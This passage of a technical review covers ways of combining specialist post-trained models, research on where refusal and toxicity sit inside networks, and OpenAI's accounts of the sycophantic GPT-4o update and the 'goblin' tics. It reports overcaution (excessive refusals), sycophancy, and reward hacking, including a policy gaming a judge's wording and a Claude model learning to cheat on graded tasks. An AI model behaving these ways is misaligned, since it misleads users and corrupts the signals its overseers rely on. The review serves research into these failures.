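| Retrained, post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Retrained, mid-training and post-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Merged weights, no mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
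| Merged weights, with mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

BAR's lead over the baseline that scored 47.8 is hard to interpret, because that model did not have the mid-training that BAR's maths and code experts received. Full retraining is a closer comparison, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR, with almost all of the difference coming from code. BAR is also larger and needs more computation for each answer, because it has five sets of feed-forward blocks where the retrained models have one. But full retraining requires the original pre-training checkpoint and all the mid-training data, which most developers who adapt someone else's model do not have.

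BAR had the highest average safety score of the three, as one would expect if later reinforcement learning had eroded safety in the retrained models. But it did worse on harmless requests from WildJailbreak, which test for excessive refusals, scoring 88.0 against 98.8 for the model with retrained post-training. The safety expert had scored 88.4 before it was combined with the others, so BAR seems to have kept the expert's excessive caution along with its ability to refuse harmful requests.

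These results are only indirect evidence about preference training, because the safety expert learned from example answers and the reinforcement learning for maths and code used automatic checks. A safety expert trained with a reward model might change the shared weights more and be harder to combine with the others.

Chat is the category closest to what human preference judgements measure, and BAR did worst there relative to the alternatives. It scored 10.2 points below the original model, while the retrained models scored 5.0 and 5.7 points below it. Most of this loss came before the experts were combined, since the separate experts scored only 38.1 to 42.5, possibly because each domain expert started from the pre-trained model and had to learn conversation again from general examples mixed into its SFT data. When trained without those examples, the safety expert scored just 19.8 in chat.

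Plain weight merging did much worse than BAR. When the specialists had gone through mid-training, merging produced an almost useless model, probably because their weights had diverged too far to be averaged. T-Tech's specialists were probably much closer together, since each had a single round of reinforcement learning from the same SFT checkpoint. An earlier method, Branch-Train-MiX, uses a router to combine completely separate networks. It scored 46.7 overall and 62.1 in maths, where it beat BAR, but only 32.1 in code.

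### Adding and replacing experts

The main practical argument for BAR is that updates take less compute. Suppose that training on one domain takes one unit of compute, and a developer adds four domains one at a time. Training a separate expert for each domain takes 4 units in total, while retraining on all the domains so far at each step takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. For ten domains, the totals would be 10 and 55.

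This calculation favours BAR somewhat. A two-expert model takes more computation to train than an ordinary one, and the developer must retrain the router after every addition. If all four domains are ready at once, both approaches take about 4 units. BAR also needs more computation to run as experts are added. With four of its five experts active for each token, the overall score fell only to 48.2, but with three it fell to 36.8, so developers cannot save much computation by leaving experts idle. To replace the original model underneath, they must retrain every expert.

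Morrison and colleagues also tested replacing one expert at a time. A better code expert, trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, raised the combined model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9. A maths expert with added reinforcement learning raised the maths score from 43.2 to 56.2. In both cases, no other category fell by more than half a point. This is good evidence of component-level control, because the team measured side effects across all seven categories.

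Adding a new expert had larger side effects. When the team added a code expert to a model that had only the anchor and maths experts, its code score rose from 20.2 to 48.1, but its chat score fell from 43.4 to 38.5. The model kept its maths skill but lost some of the general conversation ability that the anchor was supposed to protect.

### Distilling several teachers into one student

Developers of larger models often combine specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model generates an answer to a prompt, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward those of the teacher, which is the specialist for the prompt's domain.

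The loss at each position is the KL divergence from the student's probabilities p to the teacher's probabilities q, summed over every possible token v:

Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Suppose the pharmacy assistant is the student and has written "Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril is". For the next word, it gives "fine" a probability of 0.6, "risky" 0.3 and "common" 0.1, while a safety teacher gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is 0.78. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.05. The teacher's probabilities give the student a target for every token, unlike a reward model's single score.

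The student trains on its own answers so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. If it writes "fine", the teacher's probabilities for the next words may favour "only if your doctor has approved it". A student trained only on the teacher's answers might never see that situation, because the teacher would rarely have written "fine".

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method in a model with 250 billion parameters. Upstage, a Korean developer, first trained a general model with SFT and reinforcement learning, then used further SFT and reinforcement learning to make twelve specialists. Three specialise in reasoning (maths, science and code) and five in tool use, including coding, search and office tasks. The other four cover instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer when the model does not know).

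In the final stage, each prompt goes to one of the twelve teachers. The student is trained only to match that teacher, with no extra reward for a correct or well-liked answer. According to Upstage, this means the student has no reward to exploit in this stage, and the developer does not have to balance a reward against the teacher's guidance. The student also has to write only one answer per prompt. However, the student is less likely to become better than its teachers, and it can still inherit any fault that a teacher picked up from its own reward.

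Only one teacher scores each answer, so adding teachers does not increase the scoring computation. Twelve models of this size will not fit in the graphics processors' memory together, so Upstage keeps one teacher loaded at a time and groups the answers by teacher to limit swapping.

Solar Open 2 scores well against open models of similar size, but these scores are weak evidence about distillation because Upstage also changed the model's architecture, pre-training data and agent tasks. The main results omit the scores of the twelve specialists and a joint-training baseline, so they do not show how much of the specialists' skill the student kept or whether one network could have learned everything together.

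### Preference training inside one specialist

Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes in more detail how a developer trains a specialist on preferences. Reflection AI used on-policy distillation to merge two experts into Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The agentic expert learned coding, search and other tool use, and the alignment expert learned to converse well, follow instructions and stay faithful to its sources.

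For the alignment expert, people compared answers from recent checkpoints with answers from other models on 200 to 300 prompts, and the team collected new judgements every two weeks. The judges also rated nine qualities, such as correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Reflection AI used these judgements to calibrate a language model that served as the reward model. During training, the reward model rated each answer against a fixed answer from another model on a five-level scale, from strongly worse to strongly better.

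The people judging the model cared most about coverage in the weaker early checkpoints and more about focus as the model improved. A reward model calibrated only at the start would therefore have become less accurate. With a separate alignment expert, a developer can update the reward model and train that expert further without changing the agentic expert, at least until merging the two.

The alignment expert developed an unwanted habit even though it was trained separately from the other experts. To teach it to work with users, Reflection AI included tool-use tasks in which a simulated user withheld information that the model had to ask for. The expert then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. In the pharmacy example, it might ask why the patient wants ibuprofen before giving a warning that applies in any case. The team added two graders to the preference reward.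 One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised holding back an answer, for example by asking for clarification first. The unnecessary questions then became less common.

The same expert also had to learn when to say it did not know the answer. It received 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right was above 50%. An earlier version of this reward had five levels and distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, so the policy learned to exploit the reward through its choice of words. Training on abstention can also make a model refuse too often elsewhere, so an alignment specialist still has to balance several conflicting aims within one set of weights.

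### How much skill the student recovers

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the specialists' improvement reaches a combined model. It defines recovery as the combined model's average gain over the starting model, divided by the specialists' average gain when each is tested in its own domain. A recovery of 100% means the combined model matches the specialists on average.

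The main test used six specialists in areas such as instruction following, reasoning, image understanding and business tasks. Each had been trained with large-scale SFT and reinforcement learning, so they differed more from the starting model than the specialists in most public studies. A student model learns less effectively from a teacher when the two assign high probability to different tokens.

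The researchers therefore started the student from an average of the original model and all six specialists. This brought the student's likely tokens closer to the teachers', although the average was not good enough as a finished model. They then trained mainly on requests that a specialist could answer and the original model could not. They gave each teacher equal influence, regardless of the length of its answers, and used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to limit drift. In a short final stage, they trained the student further in domains where it still lagged.

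| Method | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| SFT on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Simple multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best weight merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| *Branch and Consolidate* | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 73.67 | 100% |

The improvement in recovery from 79.8% to 97.0% amounts to only 0.62 points, because the specialists were on average only 3.57 points better than the starting model. Four of the six domains used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. In a second test with an open 4-billion-parameter model and five domains, recovery was 97.5%, compared with 94.1% for the best earlier method.

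Liang and colleagues compared their recipe with other ways of combining the same specialists, but their main results do not include a model trained jointly on all six domains. High recovery therefore shows that distillation preserved the specialists' skills, but not that training specialists was better than training one network from the start.

The final stage also shows how hard it is to improve one skill after distillation without weakening others. It raised general reasoning, the lagging skill, from 76.76 to 78.90, but business understanding fell from 81.68 to 80.90 and domain reasoning from 69.69 to 68.80. The net effect was still positive.

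### What control survives the combination

BAR keeps the experts in the model that users receive. A developer can replace the code expert, average the shared weights again and retrain the router, and Morrison and colleagues' tests suggest that other skills will change little. Distillation and weight merging produce one ordinary network, and the specialists exist only in the developer's files. The developer can still retrain and test a specialist separately, but must combine the specialists again before users see any difference. Merging again is quick, whereas distilling again takes another training run, and either can change every weight in the product.

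BAR keeps its experts separate after combining them, but this may be less useful for diagnosis. The router's weights show how much each expert contributed to a token, but in the best version all five experts contribute to every token, and they share the same attention blocks. When the team allowed only one expert per token, the maths score fell to 12.2, about half that of the original model. A bad answer may therefore not come from any single expert, and the researchers did not test whether the router's weights help trace bad answers to particular experts.

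When a distilled model fails on a request, the developer can send the same request to the teacher that covers it. If the pharmacy assistant wrongly approves ibuprofen and the safety teacher does too, the fault probably lies in the safety teacher's training. If the teacher gives the right warning, the developer should look at the distillation, perhaps at whether it included similar requests. Developers can run this check only if they keep the teachers after distillation.

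The way prompts are assigned to teachers could also affect coherence. A plain question about ibuprofen and lisinopril might go to the safety teacher, while a request for a two-sentence answer about them might go to the instruction-following teacher. If one teacher warns about the kidneys and the other omits the warning to save space, the student can learn to give different advice depending on the wording. This contradiction could go unnoticed even if each teacher does well on its own benchmarks and the student recovers nearly all of their gains.

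## Studies of what preference training changes inside a model

RLHF and DPO adjust all of a network's weights together, but the finished network might still contain separable parts, such as a group of weights that produces refusals and little else. If so, developers could inspect or adjust that part much as they would a separate filter. Some researchers have looked for such parts in trained models, and others have tried to confine preference training to a part of the network they chose in advance.

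### Toxicity after DPO

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's hidden representation, scaled by how active the neuron is. Some of these patterns make particular words more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the hidden representation, then selected the 128 neurons whose patterns most resembled what the classifier had learned.

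Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights, including the toxic neurons' patterns, had barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden representation so that these neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they confirmed this by making a small change to the trained model that brought the toxicity back. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy favours many small changes over one large one.

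Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from changes in the toxic neurons' activity. They used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one model or run into another to see how the output changes. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to the average activity those neurons had after DPO. This reproduced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

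The rest of the reduction was spread across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of them pushed the model less toward toxic language than before, and the others pushed it more. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that pushed less, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and about 85% and 94% as far in the other two. But all four patched models were worse than the DPO models at continuing Wikipedia sentences, so the neurons that pushed more may help to preserve ordinary writing.

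*Alignment is Localized* (2025) seems to contradict this. The paper describes patching activity from a preference-trained Llama 3.2 1B into its base model, one layer at a time. Patching the middle layers had the largest effect, and a small number of directions accounted for it. A direction is a combination of activity across many neurons, so a change can be concentrated in one layer and one direction and still involve thousands of neurons. A developer might be able to strengthen or weaken such a direction, but would have no small set of neurons to repair. The result also comes from a single pair of small models.

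### How three training objectives distribute refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training objective affects where refusal is located in the model. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, reasoning SFT and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Reasoning SFT added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful. ORPO learns from pairs of answers, as DPO does, but without a reference policy.

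The training data matched only roughly across methods, although the paper describes the comparison as controlled. Both kinds of SFT used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 4,000 concerned safety. ORPO also needs a rejected answer for each prompt, so its 11,179 prompts came from the original safety dataset, apparently without the 16,000 ordinary instructions. Some differences between ORPO and the other two methods may therefore come from the data.

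The table gives the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, and the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused.

| Training | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, wrongful refusals | Gemma, harmful answers | Gemma, wrongful refusals | Qwen, harmful answers | Qwen, wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
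| SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues measured how the models' internal activity at each layer differed between the harmful and harmless prompts in 256 pairs. They then used patching to find which layers, feed-forward blocks and attention heads affected refusal. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention block.

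In Llama, the component with the largest effect was an attention head after SFT and a single feed-forward block after reasoning SFT, while ORPO spread the effect over many feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect almost evenly across the components, but reasoning SFT left it uneven. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated under all three objectives. The distribution of the effect thus depended on both the objective and the model. In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced internal differences between harmful and harmless prompts that were more similar to each other than to the difference produced by reasoning SFT.

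### The claimed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe alignment should have three properties. Refusal should be distributed, so that it does not depend on a few fragile components. It should be separable from capability, so that developers can strengthen it without making the model less capable. And it should be correctable through small edits to individual components. They report that none of the three training objectives produced all three properties.

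The first and third properties conflict because editing one component does little when many contribute to the same behavior. In Gemma after SFT, adjusting a single attention head barely improved safety, probably because other components compensated. But concentration did not guarantee control either, since adjusting the most influential head in Llama after SFT made the model repeat itself.

Adjusting whole layers worked better in some models. In Gemma after reasoning SFT, strengthening refusal in the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most cut harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points and changed accuracy on exam questions little. In Llama, the same kind of adjustment reduced exam accuracy to 4% or less under every objective. Separability therefore seems to depend at least as much on the base model as on the objective.

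The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. Nguyen and colleagues define separability by whether an adjustment preserves capability, but they judge that ORPO lacks this property because it refused too many harmless requests. Their main objection to reasoning SFT is that writing out the reasoning takes extra computation, but computation is not one of the three properties. The trade-off is better read as a description of nine trained models than as a rule for future methods. The measurements are also noisy. Between two runs of the same Gemma model under matched conditions, the verdict on 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

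### Training preferences into one added layer

Developers can avoid the search for separable parts by deciding in advance which weights preference training may change. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) put a new layer before an SFT model's first layer. The new layer starts as a copy of the first one with its output weights set to zero, so it initially passes its input on unchanged. DPO then trains only this layer, which makes up about 2% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike an external corrector, the added layer is inside the model and doesn't take a finished draft as input.

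When the model is in use, the text goes through it along two paths, one with the new layer and one without. Each path gives every possible next token a raw score, and the system mixes the two:

mixed score = λ · (score with the layer) + (1 − λ) · (score without it)

Setting λ to 0 gives the SFT model, 1 gives the preference-trained model, and values above 1 exaggerate the difference between them. According to the formula for the optimal policy, this mixing approximates retraining with a penalty weight of β/λ. In the earlier example with three possible answers about ibuprofen, the probability of the full warning would be 20% at λ = 0, 35% at 0.5, 53% at 1 and 80% at 2. The developer can change λ without retraining, but the model has to run its later layers twice for each token.

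The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. The Arena-Hard results are win rates. A larger language model gave the two turns of each conversation scores out of 10.

| System | Arena-Hard | First turn | Second turn | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (λ = 0) | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2% |
| DPO on all weights | 45.5% | 8.21 | 7.80 | – |
| Added layer, λ = 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8% |
| Added layer, λ = 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7% |
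| Added layer, λ = 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0% |
| Added layer, λ = 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5% |

On single requests, the added layer at λ = 1 did about as well as DPO applied to all the weights. But as λ rose, maths performance and the second reply in a conversation both got worse. These declines were much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where maths performance fell below its starting point only at λ = 2.

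Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in second-turn performance to the preference data, which contained only single-turn requests. A second pass of SFT on longer conversations raised the second-turn score at λ = 2 to 7.06, which supports their explanation. However, DPO on all the weights improved the second-turn score with the same single-turn data. That run also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the comparison cannot show whether training only one layer caused the drop.

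The setting λ acts at one place in the network but affects several behaviours. In Qwen, raising it changed truthfulness, maths and coherence across turns together. A developer can limit the damage by changing λ during a conversation. With λ at 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second, the second-turn score was 7.71.

A developer can also use the layer to diagnose errors. If the pharmacy assistant says "yes, that's fine", the developer can set λ to 0 and resend the request. If the bad answer remains, the model could already make the mistake before preference training.

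### Separate modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

A single added layer mixes all the preferences. In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) tried to give each value its own weights. Their system, TrinityX, keeps a base model such as Llama 2 7B frozen and adds three low-rank modules. A low-rank module stores a change to a large table of weights as the product of two thinner tables. A rank-8 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 table takes 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

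The team trained one module on general instructions, one on safe answers and one on truthful answers. At each feed-forward block, a router then combines their outputs:

y = α₁ · y_helpful + α₂ · y_harmless + α₃ · y_honest

Each α depends on the text being processed and on its module's fixed importance. The design resembles a mixture of domain experts, with values in place of domains. The main baseline was H³Fusion, an earlier method that combines separately aligned models. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, and lower is better in the middle column.

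| System | Helpfulness (win rate) | Unsafe answers | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.8% | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| Helpfulness module alone | 89.0% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Harmlessness module alone | 81.5% | 23.1% | 80.2% |
| Honesty module alone | 85.5% | 2.1% | 63.0% |
| TrinityX, all three | 96.8% | 30.0% | 98.7% |
| H³Fusion, combined | 80.0% | 28.8% | 41.7% |

The combination was the most helpful and truthful, but it gave many more unsafe answers than the harmlessness module alone and slightly more than H³Fusion. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims a 33.9% relative improvement in safety. A simpler version of the combination gave unsafe answers only 23.2% of the time but scored 75.0% for truthfulness.

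The modules also did not always behave as their names suggest. On Llama, the honesty module gave the fewest unsafe answers (2.1%), and the harmlessness module was more truthful than the honesty module. The 2.1% rate may be specific to Llama, because the honesty module gave between 31% and 34% unsafe answers with three other base models. With those models, it was the most truthful of the three modules, as a developer would expect.

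The closest comparison with ordinary training is an ablation that replaced the low-rank modules with traditional fine-tuning. With the router and its extra losses in place, this change raised truthfulness from 78.4% to 93.9% but also raised unsafe answers from 22.9% to 30.2%. Kashyap and colleagues compare whole configurations, so their results do not show whether a developer could retrain the honesty module without changing the other two qualities.

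### Comparing checkpoints from each training stage

Developers can also study a single network by saving a copy after each training stage. This divides the training in time without changing the network.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, used this approach on survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of their 864 questions, 29 concerned topics that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance. They scored each answer by its distance from the country's average response:

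accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / range of the scale

If the survey average is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, its accuracy is 1 − 1.1/3, or about 0.63. The table tracks the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, on the 29 sensitive questions.

| Checkpoint | Refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
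| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, while the answers the model did give became no less accurate. The checkpoints suggest that later training taught the model to withhold answers about these countries. Someone who saw only the final model might instead conclude that it knew too little about them and needed more data.

Another possible explanation is that the model increasingly refused the questions it would have got wrong. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities that models gave to the survey's answer options just as a refusal began. Across their 26 models, the answers implied by these probabilities had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The measure is reliable only as an average over many questions, and the gap did not appear in a broader set of 222 sensitive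 questions.

They also searched for a part of the model that produces the refusals. In Tülu 3 8B they found a recurring pattern of activity, already present after DPO, that appeared on 28.6% of the sensitive questions and on none of the benign ones. But they found no comparably selective pattern in OLMo or Llama, and even in Tülu 3, suppressing it shifted the predicted survey answers in the expected direction in only 16 of 30 repetitions. The comparison of training stages generalized better across models, since the gap between refusals of sensitive and benign questions grew with each stage in both the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families.

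A developer could do the same for the pharmacy assistant by sending the ibuprofen question to every saved checkpoint. If the SFT checkpoint's answer includes the warning and the DPO checkpoint's answer is "yes, that's fine", the comparisons used for DPO are the first thing to check. The test shows the stage at which the answer changed, but a developer can't learn from it which comparison was responsible or whether the fault also depended on something the model learned earlier.

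### Where a behaviour sits and why the model learned it

Most of these studies used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six preference-training methods in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and warns that the patterns it found may not hold in models with 70 billion or more. It also notes that its tools show what information researchers can read from a model's activity, not which components the model needs to produce a behaviour. Patching gives stronger evidence about which components are needed because it changes the activity and measures the result.

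Studies that search for relevant parts inside a model have also concentrated on toxicity and refusal, which classifiers and simple text matching can recognise. Omissions, such as a missing kidney warning, are harder to detect. None of these studies tested whether a model gives compatible answers when the same question is reworded.

Even a perfect map of a model's components would not show what in training caused a fault. If an investigator found the direction that makes the pharmacy assistant too reassuring, it could still have come from the pre-training text, the SFT examples or the labellers' preferences. To find out which, the investigator would have to examine the training data, change it and train again. Mu and colleagues did this when their policy refused every safe request, and they corrected the fault without knowing where in the network it was.

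## Company accounts of failures in deployed models

A developer investigating a fault in a widely used product can examine the training data, the reward signals and records of real conversations, which outside researchers rarely see. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such investigations, one into an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and one into models that kept mentioning goblins. In both cases OpenAI had divided the training signal among several rewards but trained a single network on them.

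### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy makes a model less coherent because its answers depend on the user's opinion. For example, a sycophantic pharmacy assistant might warn a worried patient about ibuprofen but tell a confident one that it's fine.

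OpenAI built its updates from many small changes to post-training. It tested the changes independently, combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch. During reinforcement learning, it scored answers with weighted reward signals for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence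 of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, explained the problem more simply as the result of focusing too much on short-term feedback.

### How changes can pass alone and fail together

Suppose a patient tells the pharmacy assistant that they have taken ibuprofen with lisinopril for weeks and feel fine, so the combination must be safe. The assistant can agree or correct them. The primary reward scores the correction 0.6 points higher than agreement. The developer is testing two new rewards that each score agreement 0.4 points higher than the correction. The table uses the formula for the optimal policy, with a penalty weight of 1 and a reference policy that is equally likely to give either answer.

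| Rewards in use | Correction's lead in total reward | Probability of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.6 | 65% |
| Primary and first new reward | 0.2 | 55% |
| Primary and second new reward | 0.2 | 55% |
| All three | −0.2 | 45% |

The assistant still usually corrects the patient with either new reward alone, but usually agrees with both in place. The effects of the two rewards add up, so no unusual interaction is needed to produce this result. A developer who checked only which answer was more common would approve both changes. Measuring how often the assistant corrected the patient would show a fall of ten points from each change, and the developer could then predict the result of combining them.

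Separate tests can therefore catch this kind of failure if they measure the right quality and the developer keeps track of small losses. OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy. It also hasn't published the weights of its rewards or the effect of each change, so outsiders can't tell whether the effects added up in this way or the changes interacted.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI ran the updated model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly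 with harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the launch process. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between answers, and their patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the model should have done well on that measure whether or not its advice was sound. Other forms of reward over-optimisation carry the same danger. Developers who divide the reward into parts still need a final test that doesn't share the bias of any one part.

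### Undoing the update

OpenAI watched early use of the model for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The new prompt changed the model's input and the rollback replaced the whole network, so neither step removed the thumbs reward's effect from the updated network. The rollback also took away whatever was good in the update. OpenAI could leave the reward out of a later training run but could not remove its effect from a finished model. The rollback was still fast and fairly predictable, because people had already been using the older version. Speed mattered more than precision because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT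 each week.

OpenAI called its diagnosis of the sycophancy an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The most direct test would have been to retrain the update without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and see whether the sycophancy went away, but the company reported no such run. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

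### Tracing the goblins

The goblin habit was easier to measure, because investigators could count how often a word appeared. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

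Creature words became more common again a few months later, with GPT-5.4. This time the investigators found that they were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

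That ratio shows where the habit was concentrated but not what caused it. The playful prompt alone could produce some mentions of goblins, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. But the word had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying the habit.

The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, contrasting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If neither the words nor anything that went with them had affected the reward, the figure should have been near 50%. OpenAI didn't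 publish how much the scores differed or how many datasets there were.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. An investigator could test whether the word itself raises the score by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in an answer and scoring both versions. OpenAI does not describe such a test.

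### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but users of other personalities were seeing goblins too. To find out why, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. The rate rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. If it had tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, for example, it might have tripled from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. An increase that small can still affect many users, because other responses outnumbered Nerdy ones by 39 to 1.

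The most likely reason is that the personalities share one set of weights. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts, unless something else in training discourages it. The Nerdy reward could not discourage goblins in ordinary answers because it never scored those answers.

The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as SFT examples. If a playful answer that mentioned a goblin earned a high reward, it could become one of these examples, and the next model would learn the habit even without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which had become tics in the same way. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality,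 but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 had.

Rewarded habits don't always spread this widely. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments with different results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty graded tasks, and it learned to cheat. The cheating spread to other graded tasks, but the model behaved no worse than the ordinary one on requests unrelated to grading. It misbehaved on those requests only when the researchers made them look like graded tasks. A developer who rewards a behaviour in one condition therefore has to test whether it also appears in others.

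### What the remedies changed

| Remedy | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The choices open to users | The habit in existing models |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | Later training runs | The habit in existing models |
| Filtering creature words from the training data | Later training runs | The habit in existing models |
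| Adding an instruction to Codex | The input to GPT-5.5 | The habit in GPT-5.5's weights |

Retiring the Nerdy personality could immediately reduce mentions of goblins without changing the network. If its users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. OpenAI attributes a drop in mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking to the retirement.

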